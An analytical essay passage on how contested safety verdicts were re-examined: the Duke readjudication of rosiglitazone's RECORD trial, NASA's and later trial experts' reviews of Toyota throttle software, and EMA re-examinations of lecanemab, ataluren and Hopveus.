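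For the FDA's 2010 review, Thomas Marciniak, a medical team leader in the agency's cardiovascular division, went through 549 patients' case report forms from 56 sites (Health Imaging, *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*). He concluded that the trial had mishandled possible heart events and that "half of the errors were substantial" (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2010). He also said that he would have rejected the design as biased if anyone had asked him beforehand. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and Pink Sheet's *FDA's Marciniak vs. Unger* (2010) traced the split partly to different views of how far FDA reviewers should go in analysing a company's data themselves.

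Critics also had reasons to distrust GSK. A letter from the Senate Finance Committee to the FDA quoted a 2001 e-mail in which a company executive discussed two studies unfavourable to the drug and hoped they would "not see the light of day". GSK had examined the heart attack risk in a 2001 report that it never gave the FDA, although it did hand over the underlying data.

### One day, two decisions

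The FDA convened 33 advisers in July 2010, and twelve voted to withdraw rosiglitazone. According to BioCentury's *FDA's Avandia problem* (2010), ten wanted further limits on its use and ten wanted to keep it on sale with its existing label or an updated one.

The American and European decisions both came on 23 September 2010. The FDA kept the drug on the market but restricted its use. Existing patients could continue taking it. New patients could start only if other medicines had failed to control their blood sugar and they could not take pioglitazone, the other drug in the same class, for medical reasons. BioCentury's *U.S. restrictions, EU suspension for Avandia* reports that the FDA also ordered GSK to commission an independent review of RECORD and halted another GSK trial, TIDE.

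The European Medicines Agency recommended suspending all medicines containing rosiglitazone. Its committee concluded that the accumulated data supported an increased cardiovascular risk. Europe had already restricted the drug's use, and the committee could not identify any further measure that would reduce the risk. The suspension would remain in place until the company produced convincing data identifying a group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks.

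The two agencies differed over what to do while the evidence was uncertain. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told reporters the agency was restricting access "as a matter of prudence" because it did not know whether the signal was valid (WBUR, *U.S. Restricts, E.U. Bans Controversial Diabetes Pill*, 2010). Under the European condition, GSK would lose if the uncertainty persisted, whereas in the United States the drug remained available to a few patients in the meantime.

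Woodcock also explained why RECORD had not reassured the agency. The advisers had questioned how the trial classified events, and in remarks carried by The Hospitalist she described it as an open-label trial whose results "we can't rely on". A readjudication could address how events were classified, but the trial would still have been open-label.

### How the Duke team worked

GSK commissioned and paid for the work by the Duke Clinical Research Institute, a university research group in North Carolina. *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure. GSK, the FDA and RECORD's original leaders commented on the plan before the work began. No GSK representative or member of the original committee sat on the new one, but RECORD's leaders later co-wrote the papers with the Duke team, and one of Duke's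 two principal investigators had received research grants and consulting fees from GSK.

The Duke team first searched for events that RECORD's own committee might never have seen, because that committee had reviewed only deaths and hospital admissions. A computer program scanned the trial's database for signs of a death, heart attack or stroke, including entries on forms for side effects and withdrawals. Coordinators separately read the paper files. The team found 2,101 suspected heart attacks and 496 suspected strokes. After it removed duplicates and false alarms, the doctors had 1,474 suspected heart attacks, 422 suspected strokes and 314 deaths to judge.

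GSK removed the patients' identities, their assigned treatment and any mention of other blood-sugar drugs before sending the files to Duke. Duke's coordinators checked for remaining clues and removed any they found. The list showing who had taken rosiglitazone came in a separate transfer, which the clinical team could not open until it had finished judging.

The team then tried to fill gaps in the files. It sent 127 requests to trial sites for more information about deaths. Forty-three went unanswered, 61 sites replied that they had nothing more, and 23 sent information that established the cause of seven deaths. Another 70 requests, about heart attacks and strokes, led to two changes in classification, one in each direction. Some research sites had closed, and some countries' laws prevented access to medical records. A search firm also looked for patients who had lost contact with the trial.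 This work added 328 person-years of follow-up for deaths to a total of 25,833, an increase of just over 1 per cent.

Two doctors judged each event independently, and if they disagreed, a committee of at least three decided by consensus. They applied two sets of definitions. RECORD's original definition of a heart attack required a hospital admission, a blood test showing heart damage, and either symptoms or changes on an electrocardiogram. The FDA's new draft definition did not require an admission and also covered "silent" heart attacks, which patients do not notice but later tests reveal. RECORD's handling of these had been disputed in 2010, when GSK denied removing them from the data and said they had never been an endpoint.

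To check the judges' work, other Duke doctors reviewed a random sample of 100 heart attack and stroke cases without seeing the original decisions. They disagreed with the judges in only one case about whether an event had occurred. Among 25 sampled deaths, they found two major disagreements about the cause, both early in the work.

### The two sets of results

*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) gives the following hazard ratios for rosiglitazone against the comparison treatment, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. A ratio above 1 means more events with rosiglitazone.

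| Outcome | Original committee | Duke, original definitions | Duke, FDA draft definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) | 0.97 (0.79–1.18) |
| Cardiovascular death | 0.84 (0.59–1.18) | 0.90 (0.68–1.21) | 0.90 (0.68–1.21) |
| Heart attack | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) | 1.15 (0.82–1.62) |
| Stroke | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) | 0.82 (0.57–1.18) |
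| Death from any cause | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

Under the original definitions, the number of patients with a heart attack rose by four in each group, from 64 to 68 in the rosiglitazone group and from 56 to 60 in the comparison group. If RECORD's committee had been dismissing heart attacks among patients on the drug, the new judges should have added more patients to the rosiglitazone group than to the comparison group.

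The judges disagreed much more about individual deaths. Both committees classified the same 251 deaths, and they differed on the cause of 52, or about one in five. RECORD's rules counted unknown deaths as cardiovascular, and Duke put 184 deaths in that combined category, compared with 131 in the original analysis. The totals differed mainly because Duke's doctors tended to call the cause "unknown" when the file had little information, while the original committee more often chose a non-cardiovascular cause. In 17 of these cases, the original committee had chosen cancer. The differences fell fairly evenly across the trial's two groups, so the hazard ratio moved only from 0.84 to 0.90.

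This is good evidence that bias in classifying the recorded events did not produce RECORD's result, but weaker evidence that the classifications were right. Of the 314 deaths they judged, Duke's doctors classified 77 as cardiovascular, 117 as non-cardiovascular and 120 as unknown. If many of the unknown deaths had nothing to do with the heart, counting them in both treatment groups would pull the hazard ratio towards 1 and could hide a real difference. In a non-inferiority trial, that would help the drug's maker. The figure for deaths from any cause avoids this problem because nobody has to decide why a patient died, and it showed no sign of extra deaths with rosiglitazone.

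Duke's doctors thought about 35 per cent of the events lacked enough information for a confident decision. When the team analysed only the well-documented events, the hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.09 (interval 0.75 to 1.60). When it counted only events that occurred while patients were taking their assigned drugs, or within 30 days of stopping, the ratio was 1.17 (0.81 to 1.70). Neither analysis points to a hidden harm, though both are too imprecise to exclude one.

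### What the same records could not settle

The Duke team could judge only events that had been recorded. Follow-up for heart attacks and strokes was incomplete for 15.5 per cent of the rosiglitazone patients, or about 340 people. If 20 of them, less than 1 per cent of the whole rosiglitazone group, had unrecorded heart attacks and no patient in the comparison group did, the ratio for heart attacks would rise from 1.13 to about 1.5 and become statistically significant. Nothing suggests that the missing events were so unevenly divided, and follow-up was slightly worse in the comparison group. RECORD's overall heart attack rate was also similar to the rates in other diabetes trials, which makes it less likely that the sites missed large numbers of events.

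The open-label design could also have affected the records themselves. A doctor who trusted the drug might have attributed a patient's chest pain to indigestion and ordered no blood test, leaving the blinded judges no evidence of a heart attack. After the publicity of 2007, a worried doctor might have tested rosiglitazone patients more readily. To look for effects of publicity, the Duke team analysed events up to the publication of RECORD's interim results in June 2007 and found a hazard ratio for heart attacks of 1.11, close to the overall figure. That analysis cannot detect a bias present from the start, and Mahaffey and colleagues acknowledged that they could not overcome the other biases an open-label design might introduce.

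Reviewing the same files again could not have made the estimate of heart attack risk much more precise, because too few patients had heart attacks. The original committee counted 120 such patients, and Duke counted 128. The confidence interval still ran from a 20 per cent reduction in risk to a 59 per cent increase, a range that included the 43 per cent increase Nissen and Wolski had reported. By a standard approximation, if rosiglitazone really did raise the risk by 43 per cent, a trial with 128 heart attacks would have had only about an even chance of producing a statistically significant result. An 80 per cent chance would have required about 245 heart attacks.

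Most of the 42 earlier trials in the meta-analysis compared rosiglitazone with a placebo, while RECORD compared it with two established drugs. Even if RECORD had been run perfectly, it would not have measured the drug's effect against no treatment.

### The 2013 vote and the FDA's decision

FDA advisers met on 5 and 6 June 2013 to discuss the readjudication. Most of the agency's reviewers supported it. Preston Dunnmon, a medical reviewer in Marciniak's division, called it "well conceived, well executed, and comprehensive", quoted in MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*. He saw no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated the safety results, but his conclusions did not cover the effects of the open-label design.

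Marciniak disagreed strongly. According to BioCentury's *FDA defends RECORD data* (2013), he accused GSK of giving the FDA incomplete data and said Duke might have received incomplete data too. He thought the FDA, not GSK, should have sent the files to Duke. Senior officials rejected his claims that the data had been mishandled. His suspicion may have been wrong, but his suggestion about the files was sensible and would have been easy to carry out. Because GSK had supplied and redacted the files, the Duke team's good work could not by itself reassure anyone who thought the company had left something out.

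The 26 voting members had to decide what to do about the restrictions, not whether the drug was safe. BioCentury's *FDA panel backs looser Avandia REMS* (2013) reports that 13 voted to modify the restrictions, seven to remove them, five to keep them unchanged and one to withdraw the drug. Twelve of the 13 who voted for modification wanted looser rules. All the members said they could not completely rule out a risk. According to Pink Sheet's *Avandia Committee Gives Split Vote To Drug, But FDA Clear Winner*, the readjudication had persuaded them that RECORD's findings were reliable but had not removed their doubts about the drug.

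On 25 November 2013, the FDA announced that it would lift the limits on who could prescribe, dispense and receive rosiglitazone. It kept a requirement that manufacturers offer doctors training about the heart risks, although its own review staff, when polled, had favoured ending the whole programme. The FDA dropped that requirement in December 2015, saying that the manufacturers had provided the training and that monitoring had found no new safety problem.

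Woodcock said in 2013 that "our level of concern is considerably reduced" (quoted in American College of Cardiology, *FDA Relaxes Prescription Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2014). That was a fair reading of the evidence, because the 2007 signal had been fragile from the beginning and Duke had removed one serious reason for distrusting the largest trial. Duke Health (2013) went further, announcing that the analysis had "found no increased risk of cardiovascular events", whereas the paper reported no statistically significant difference and said that an increase in heart attacks of about 60 per cent remained possible. The FDA said that the data did not show an increased risk compared with metformin and a sulfonylurea, which is accurate but easy to mistake for proof of safety.

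The readjudication was also poorly suited to meeting the condition that European regulators had set in 2010. GSK had to identify patients for whom the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, but a second count of RECORD's heart attacks did not measure benefits.

Patient-level data from the shorter trials offered one way to get more evidence without giving anyone the drug again. Researchers with the individual records can look for heart attacks that the published summaries left out and can account for how long each patient was treated, which Nissen and Wolski could not do. Pooling the trials would also supply more events than RECORD had. But the result would depend on what doctors in short trials had noticed and written down. Patients who left a trial early are a particular problem because in 66 per cent of the 54 trials, the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group than in the rosiglitazone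 group.

Mahaffey and colleagues thought only a large, double-blind randomised trial could settle the question about heart attacks. The TIDE trial had been evaluating rosiglitazone's effects on the heart until the FDA halted it in September 2010, the same day the agency ordered the review of RECORD. TIDE was still on hold when Mahaffey and colleagues published their results.

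## Toyota: NASA's search for an electronic cause of unintended acceleration

In 2010, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA engineers to find out whether faulty electronics could make Toyota cars accelerate on their own. NHTSA had blamed loose floor mats, sticking pedals and drivers who pressed the wrong pedal, but many owners did not believe it. NASA could run new tests, whereas the Duke doctors who re-examined the rosiglitazone trial had mostly old files to work with. But NASA had only four months with Toyota's software. It found no electronic cause for the serious incidents, but said this did not prove that the electronics were sound. In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard from software experts who had studied the code for longer, and it held Toyota responsible for a fatal crash.

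### Why critics doubted NHTSA

Toyota introduced an electronic throttle in the Camry in the 2002 model year. Earlier Camrys had a mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle valve, which controls how much air enters the engine. In the new system, two sensors measure the pedal's position, and a computer uses their signals to control how far a motor opens the valve. In principle, an electronic fault could open the throttle while the driver's foot was off the pedal.

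NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) describes eight investigations of unintended acceleration in Toyotas since 2000. Two led to recalls, both because a mat or a trim panel could trap the pedal. The other six all involved petitions from outside the agency, and none led to a recall. One of them examined the electronic throttle directly, and NHTSA closed it in July 2004, partly because of explanations Toyota's engineers had given in technical meetings. Much of that information was confidential, so NHTSA could not show it to the people it needed to convince. More petitions followed in 2005, 2006, 2008 and 2009.

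In August 2009, a Lexus that a dealer had lent to a customer crashed near San Diego, killing four people. Investigators found the accelerator pedal melted onto a floor mat made for a different model. Another customer had reported a trapped pedal in the same car three days earlier. By the end of January 2010, Toyota had recalled more than seven million vehicles for trapped or sticking pedals. The recalls were consistent with NHTSA's mechanical explanation, but they also showed that a 2007 recall of floor mats had been insufficient.

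Congressional committees held seven hearings in the next four months. A professor from Southern Illinois University described how he had made some Toyotas accelerate by introducing faults into their circuits, and other witnesses questioned whether NHTSA had the expertise to find an electronic defect.

NHTSA had good arguments against an electronic cause. Many drivers said they had braked hard and the car had not slowed, which would mean the brakes had failed at the same moment as the throttle. Inspectors found no such brake failures. Of the 75 fatal incidents reported by the end of 2010, 22 involved vehicles without an electronic throttle. The number of complaints was also a poor guide to the number of incidents, because 71 per cent of complaints about Toyotas arrived after the company announced its pedal recall in October 2009.

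The burden of proof also favoured Toyota. To force a recall, NHTSA would have had to prove in court that a defect existed and posed an unreasonable risk. If nobody could establish why a car had accelerated, the model stayed on the road. In an FDA hearing, by contrast, the burden is on whoever says a drug is safe.

In March 2010, NHTSA commissioned NASA to examine Toyota's throttle system and the National Academies to study the safety of vehicle electronics more broadly.

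### Tests on cars and circuits

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) examined whether the throttle system had weaknesses that could cause unintended acceleration, and whether these could realistically occur in ordinary driving. The engineers had access to Toyota's designs, source code and staff. They started by assuming that a flaw existed and looked for faults that would leave no error code, because that was what owners had described. They concentrated on the 2005 Camry, which had a consistently high rate of complaints.

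NASA never found a car that would repeat the unintended acceleration. It put the rate of reported incidents at about one in 1.4 billion miles. At that rate, the 35 million miles of system testing Toyota logged from 2005 to 2010 would produce about one fortieth of a reported incident. Even if owners reported only one incident in ten, Toyota could easily have driven that far without seeing one.

The team therefore simulated broken wires and short circuits on test benches and in cars. Failures in the throttle, idle and transmission controls opened the throttle by less than 5 degrees, and a driver could hold the car with light braking. NASA thought the serious incidents would have required a throttle opening of more than 25 degrees.

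In one complainant's car, a tin whisker (a thin metal crystal that can grow from tin plating) had connected the outputs of the two pedal sensors. In tests with a short circuit of the same resistance, a 2005 Camry responded jumpily to a slow press of the pedal and could reach full throttle, though the throttle closed when the driver let go. Accelerating with nobody touching the pedal would have required a second fault with exactly the right resistance at the right time. NASA expected the first fault to leave error codes in many cars, and it did not see that pattern in the warranty records. However, it found whiskers in similar places in pedals that had not failed.

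The engineers also exposed six cars from complainants to radio waves of 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with about 30 in a typical certification test. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no throttle opened. Engine speed rose only when the engineers fed a strong signal directly into two pedal wires pulled out of the harness. None of the six was a 2005 model, although two were 2004 Camrys with the same generation of throttle hardware.

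### Four months with the source code

The software team worked from mid-April to mid-August 2010. According to NASA's software appendix, Toyota kept the code at an office near its US headquarters and at a law firm in San Jose, and the team had agreed not to remove it. Toyota supplied the computers and flew in specialists from Japan, who answered more than 100 formal requests. The team encrypted its tools and intermediate results because they were on Toyota's machines.

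Three programs first scanned the more than 280,000 lines of code for common mistakes, such as using a value before it has been set. Their warnings overlapped very little. NASA saw this as a reason to use several tools, but the small overlap also suggests that a fourth tool might have found more.

The team then used model checking, in which engineers describe part of a program in simplified form and a computer works through every sequence of events the description allows. They applied it to selected parts of the code, such as those that read the pedal sensors and drive the throttle motor. They found several possible errors, but all required unrealistic delays, and NASA could not connect any to unintended acceleration. The team also ran simulations of the throttle control, which they checked against real Camrys, and did not find a cause there either.

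Other parts of the work were unfinished. The engineers wanted to know whether any task in the engine computer could take too long and make others miss their deadlines. Their tool could analyse only one task at a time, although the computer constantly switched among many, and Toyota treated the exact details of its processor as a trade secret. The tasks they could check used less than 10 per cent of the time available. In mid-July, the team began building a version of Toyota's whole program that it could run and test automatically, but it had only a month and got no further than intermediate results.

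The most important gap concerned the stack, an area of memory where a program keeps temporary data. If the stack outgrows its space, it can overwrite other data. Toyota had calculated that the program would need at most 1,688 of the 4,096 bytes set aside, or 41 per cent. But its tool could not account for recursion, which Toyota's code contained in three places. A recursive function calls itself, directly or through other functions, and uses more of the stack each time.

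The processor could not detect an overflow precisely. Toyota reasoned that an overflow would eventually make the computer restart, so the absence of restarts in its tests meant that no overflow had occurred. NASA reported this reasoning without confirming it. NASA traced the recursion in one place but did not analyse it in the others. It also had data from only one Toyota test of how the car behaved when the computer restarted, and it recommended more testing.

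In its study, NASA did not evaluate the standards and processes Toyota used to manage hazards in its designs, and it could not observe signals inside the engine computer while it ran.

### What NASA concluded

NASA's main finding was that its hardware and software testing could not prove that the electronics had caused the large throttle openings owners described. It considered the electronics an unlikely cause, but said that the system was too complex for anyone to prove it could not cause unintended acceleration, and that the lack of proof that the electronics were at fault "does not vindicate the system". NASA found that a serious incident could theoretically result from either a precise pair of faults in the pedal sensors or a malfunction in the main processor's software that the monitoring system failed to detect. It found no sign of either in real cars.

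Officials described NASA's findings less carefully. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced that "the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause of high-speed acceleration in Toyotas, as Automotive Fleet reported. NHTSA wrote that NASA had found no software flaws that would cause unintended acceleration. This was accurate but omitted the unfinished work.

An unsuccessful search for a fault is more reassuring if it was likely to find one that existed. Suppose an engineer initially puts the chance that the code contains a dangerous fault at 50 per cent. If NASA's methods would have found such a fault 80 per cent of the time, their failure to find one should lower that estimate to about 17 per cent. With a detection rate of 30 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 41 per cent. Nobody knows the real detection rate, but it must have been lower for stack overflows than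 for short circuits in the pedal, which NASA tested thoroughly.

NHTSA also had evidence that did not depend on the software analysis. In 2010, its inspectors examined cars from recent incidents and read their event data recorders, which store information from just before a crash. Except in one case of a trapped pedal, the recorders indicated that drivers had been pressing the accelerator and had not braked, or had braked only in the last second or so. This is strong evidence of driver error in those crashes, but weaker evidence about the 2005 Camry, whose recorder stored no data from before a crash. NASA also did not study how reliable the recorders were.

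Toyota welcomed the result. Its chief quality officer for North America, Steve St. Angelo, said the analysis should "further reinforce confidence" in its vehicles (ENEWSPF, 2011). Toyota added that the throttle system had performed reliably in more than 40 million cars and trucks worldwide. That record does not rule out a rare fault, because almost every owner could notice nothing wrong while a few had incidents. At NASA's estimate of one reported incident per 100,000 vehicles a year, a fleet of that size would produce about 400 reports a year.

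Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that had long disputed NHTSA's explanation, said the agency had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how it and NASA had reached their conclusions. The public copy of NASA's software appendix blanks out even the number of tasks in the engine program.

### The National Academies panel

The second review came from a committee of the Transportation Research Board, part of the National Academies. *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012), the committee's report, judged that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation of Toyota's throttle electronics. The committee based this judgment on NHTSA's investigations and NASA's study. The National Academies explained that the committee's task did not include examining other theories of what had caused the incidents. The committee did not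 search the code again, so it would almost certainly have missed any fault that NASA had missed.

The committee's chairman, Louis Lanzerotti, said it was unrealistic to expect NHTSA to employ people with all the specialised knowledge that vehicle electronics require. He suggested a standing advisory committee of outside experts, according to Claims Journal's *Electronics in Autos Pose New Safety Issues* (2012). Lanzerotti's committee also told NHTSA to develop a long-term strategy for overseeing electronics. Its support for the agency's decision was therefore compatible with the critics' view that NHTSA could not have settled the question alone.

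### What the experts in *Bookout v. Toyota* examined

In September 2007, a 76-year-old woman left an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry, sped down the off-ramp and crashed. She was seriously injured and her passenger died. The resulting lawsuit, *Bookout v. Toyota*, came to trial in October 2013. According to *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013), it was the first, out of several hundred such cases, in which a jury heard extensive testimony from software experts about Toyota's source code.

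The plaintiffs' main software witness was Michael Barr, whose company had studied Toyota's code for them. In an account carried in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr said his team had started from NASA's work but spent more months of labour and examined more code for more vehicles. He said the team had read the monitoring processor's software and the operating system's internals, which NASA had not had time to do. It had also calculated stack use itself, run parts of the program in a simulator and tested Camrys.

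Dunn reported in *Toyotas killer firmware* that Barr estimated stack use at about 94 per cent. That would leave roughly 250 of the 4,096 bytes free, before allowing for recursion. According to Barr, Toyota had missed some of the functions the program called and the memory the operating system needed when switching tasks.

NASA reported that the computer could detect and correct certain errors in its memory. Philip Koopman, another plaintiffs' expert, disputed this, citing trial testimony that the 2005 Camry had no such protection for its working memory (Koopman, 2014). If that testimony is right, NASA overestimated the car's defences against corrupted data.

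Barr used these weaknesses to explain the crash. He argued that corrupted memory could stop an important task he called "Task X" while the rest of the computer kept running. Task X set the throttle angle and also ran some of the fail-safes, so stopping it could leave the throttle open and disable protections at the same time. NASA had expected a serious timing or recursion fault to restart the computer, which would cut power to the throttle motor. Barr said his team had "found what the NASA team sought but couldn't find".

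### What the jury decided

Toyota blamed driver error. Barr testified that the driver had not pressed the wrong pedal and that a software malfunction had caused the crash, according to *Embedded Expert* (2013). The jury found the engine software defective and held Toyota responsible. The parties settled before the jurors could decide whether to award punitive damages. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers told Safety Research & Strategies (2013) that the jurors had been ready to award them. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed the evidence.

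The verdict did not scientifically refute NASA's finding, because jurors in a civil case need only decide which account is more likely, and these jurors were considering one crash. They had to choose between the parties' experts and could not test the code themselves. Barr's experiments could show that a Camry might lose control of its throttle if Task X stopped, but not that Task X had stopped in that car in 2007. A stopped task leaves no physical trace, and the car had not recorded what its software was doing.

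The verdict also provided little evidence about the thousands of other complaints, because a rare software fault could exist even if most drivers who reported unintended acceleration had pressed the wrong pedal. Toyota had already agreed in December 2012 to pay $1.6 billion to owners who claimed financial losses. It continued to deny their claims, and the settlement did not establish a cause either.

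Barr's evidence is more useful than the verdict for judging NASA's work. His stack calculation addressed a question NASA had left open, and the dispute over memory protection is about a component that someone can inspect. Both are reasons to think NASA was less likely to find a software fault than its conclusion suggested. Neither affects NASA's interference tests or NHTSA's evidence about brakes.

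Outsiders cannot easily decide between the two software analyses. Barr's full report stayed with the lawyers, and the version filed in court was redacted, according to *what toyota did* (2013). NASA's appendix also has gaps. Reviewers of complex software depend on its owner for access, as outside testers of AI models often do. Another team working under NASA's restrictions might well have agreed with NASA and missed the same things.

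NHTSA's response to the 2011 findings included measures that did not depend on settling the dispute. It planned to consider rules for brake override systems, which close the throttle when the driver presses the brake, whether a floor mat, a short circuit or a software error is holding it open. It also planned to consider rules on event data recorders. NASA had noted that investigators could not recover the state of a Toyota's software before an incident, and a longer study of the source code could not have supplied that information.

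## European medicines: re-examination by new lead assessors

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the European Union. If its human medicines committee (CHMP) decides against a medicine, the company can ask for a re-examination. New lead assessors then review the file, and the same committee decides again. In 2024, the committee re-examined lecanemab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease that it had refused, and recommended it for a smaller group of patients. That year it also re-examined ataluren, a treatment for a fatal muscle-wasting disease, and stood by its view that the medicine should lose its authorisation.

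A re-examination usually takes about four months, far less than the FDA's boards of outside scientists took, and the company can start one without anyone's agreement. But the procedure involves few new people and no new experiments.

### From the first opinion to the second

A committee member called the rapporteur leads the assessment of each medicine, usually with a second member as co-rapporteur. The committee has up to 210 days to decide whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. Its opinion is a recommendation to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which makes the binding decision within 67 days, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*.

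Regulation 726/2004 gives companies the right to a re-examination, and its relevant articles appear in the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024). A company must request the re-examination within 15 days of receiving a negative opinion and submit its detailed grounds within 60 days of receiving that opinion. At its next meeting after the request, the committee appoints a different rapporteur and, where necessary, a different co-rapporteur. According to procedural advice from EMA, the committee must re-examine its opinion within 60 days of receiving the grounds and attach its reasons to the final opinion. In 2023 the Commission proposed replacing the regulation as part of a wider reform of pharmaceutical law, so these details may change.

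Under the regulation, the committee may consider only the points the company raised, and only scientific data that were available when it adopted the first opinion. A company therefore cannot answer a refusal with a new trial, but it can analyse the old trial differently, which proved decisive for lecanemab.

The company may also ask the committee to consult a scientific advisory group. Each group has 12 core members, including a statistician, who are appointed for three years. The committee can add specialists for a particular meeting. Under EMA's guidance, the committee will always consult a group if the company asks early enough and gives reasons. The committee writes the questions and may disagree with the group's answers.

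EMA told people who had commented on the draft guidance that the committee's rules require its "best endeavours to ensure a new examination, independent from the first opinion". But the regulation requires new lead assessors only. The full committee votes again, so most of those voting will have taken part in the original decision. In this respect the procedure is closer to a petition for reconsideration than to an appeal. The new lead assessors may notice something their predecessors missed, but they still have to persuade colleagues who have already taken a position.

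### Experts with a stake in a rival product

The expert group is the part of the procedure most likely to include people from outside the committee. In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled on who may sit on it. The case concerned Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence that the French company D & A Pharma had applied to sell. The committee gave an unfavourable opinion in October 2019 and another in April 2020 after a re-examination, and the Commission refused the application.

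For the re-examination, the committee had consulted a specially convened group of experts. One of them was leading the European trial of another company's drug for alcohol dependence, and another advised two pharmaceutical companies on particular products. A lower court saw no problem with their involvement, reasoning that the group had reached its conclusions collectively and that D & A Pharma had not shown that either expert was biased.

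The Court of Justice disagreed and annulled the refusal. It pointed out that the group's discussions were confidential, so no company could prove what a particular expert had said or how much influence they had. An expert running a trial for a competitor had an obvious conflict, because the competitor stood to gain if Hopveus failed. The Court held that a single member with a conflict of interest is enough to taint the procedure, even if that member doesn't chair the group.

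EMA had argued that it needed to balance impartiality against expertise, which is difficult in any field where most leading specialists work with industry. The Court accepted that EMA has wide discretion in striking this balance, but it did not accept that EMA could seat a rival's investigator without restrictions to have more experts to choose from.

The ruling also affected other medicines. Within days, EMA annulled the advice its neurology group had given on lecanemab three days before the judgment, according to Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024). EMA later convened a new neurology group for ataluren as well.

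### Lecanemab: a narrower group of patients

Lecanemab, which Eisai sells as Leqembi, is an antibody that reduces deposits of the protein amyloid beta in the brain. EMA (2024) describes a trial in which 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease received either lecanemab or a placebo. Researchers measured their decline on an 18-point scale, where higher scores mean greater impairment. After 18 months, scores had risen by 1.21 points with lecanemab and 1.66 points with the placebo, a difference of 0.45.

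The drug can also cause swelling and small bleeds in the brain. Most cases caused no symptoms, but some were serious. The risk was highest in people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant. On 25 July 2024, the committee recommended refusing authorisation because it thought the benefit was too small to outweigh these risks.

In the re-examination, Eisai proposed limiting lecanemab to people with one copy of ApoE4 or none. It reanalysed the trial without the 274 patients who had two copies. EMA published results for both the whole trial and the narrower group. Readers can use these to estimate outcomes for the excluded patients, assuming that about half of them received lecanemab.

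| | All patients | One or no copy of ApoE4 | Two copies (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the trial | 1,795 | 1,521 | 274 |
| Benefit over placebo (points) | 0.45 | 0.53 | about 0 |
| Brain swelling with lecanemab | 12.6% | 8.9% | about 33% |
| Small brain bleeds with lecanemab | 16.9% | 12.9% | about 39% |

Patients with two copies made up only 15 per cent of the trial but had about 40 per cent of the swelling among people who took lecanemab. The estimate that they gained nothing from the drug is much less reliable, because it comes from a small group and rounded figures. In the narrower group, lecanemab still caused a good deal of swelling and small bleeds, given that only 1.3 per cent of patients on the placebo had swelling and 6.8 per cent had small bleeds.

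On 14 November 2024, the committee recommended lecanemab for the narrower group, with conditions. Patients must have brain scans before starting treatment and before their fifth, seventh and fourteenth doses. A controlled access programme is meant to restrict the drug to the approved group, and Eisai must run a safety study and a patient registry. Alzheimer Europe (2024), a federation of patients' associations, welcomed this caution and noted that the committee had also excluded people taking anticoagulants.

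EMA's account suggests that the committee answered a different question on re-examination rather than changing its mind. EMA pointed out in its announcement that the July opinion had concerned a broader population. Someone could reasonably believe both that lecanemab does more harm than good across all patients with early Alzheimer's disease and that it does more good than harm once the people at highest risk are excluded. The committee has never said that it was wrong in July, and its recommendation still excludes people with two copies of ApoE4.

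The committee's judgement may also have changed. It had called a benefit of 0.45 points small, and the 0.53 points in the narrower group is not much larger. EMA described the narrower group's benefit as in line with the earlier result. Swelling was still almost seven times as common with lecanemab as with the placebo. The committee had also heard from patients, carers and doctors about the need for treatments, which may have affected how it weighed a modest benefit. Because it gave no opinion on the narrower group in July, nobody can say how much of the reversal came from the new question and how much from a new attitude to risk. The new question probably explains most of it, since the committee had already identified the danger to people with two copies when it refused the drug.

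Eisai had not asked for the narrower approval in the first place. Companies often have a commercial reason to start with a broad one. Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers (2026), in *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, note that restricting a medicine to fewer patients can overcome regulators' objections but may considerably reduce its sales. A re-examination gives a company that asked for too broad an approval the chance to accept a narrower one without starting again. This doesn't always succeed. D & A Pharma had also proposed revising the uses of Hopveus, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, and the committee refused it again.

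Before deciding on lecanemab, the Commission asked the committee to consider safety information that had emerged since November. The committee replied in February 2025 that its opinion did not need updating, and the Commission authorised the drug in April.

### Ataluren: four opinions against renewal

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease, mostly of boys, in which the muscles gradually waste away. Ataluren, which PTC Therapeutics sells as Translarna, is for patients with a type of mutation that stops their cells from making the full dystrophin protein. In theory, the drug helps the cells read past the mutation. EMA was uncertain whether it worked, but few other treatments existed, so in 2014 the drug received a conditional authorisation that required PTC to run further studies.

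The first of these, study 020, did not confirm a benefit, but it suggested that ataluren might help boys whose ability to walk was already declining. In 2016 the committee therefore asked PTC to test the drug in this group. The resulting trial, study 041, had 360 participants, 185 of them in the group researchers expected to benefit most. After 72 weeks, the distance those boys could walk in six minutes had fallen by about 82 metres with ataluren and 90 metres with a placebo. EMA (2024) gives a probability of 0.36 that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

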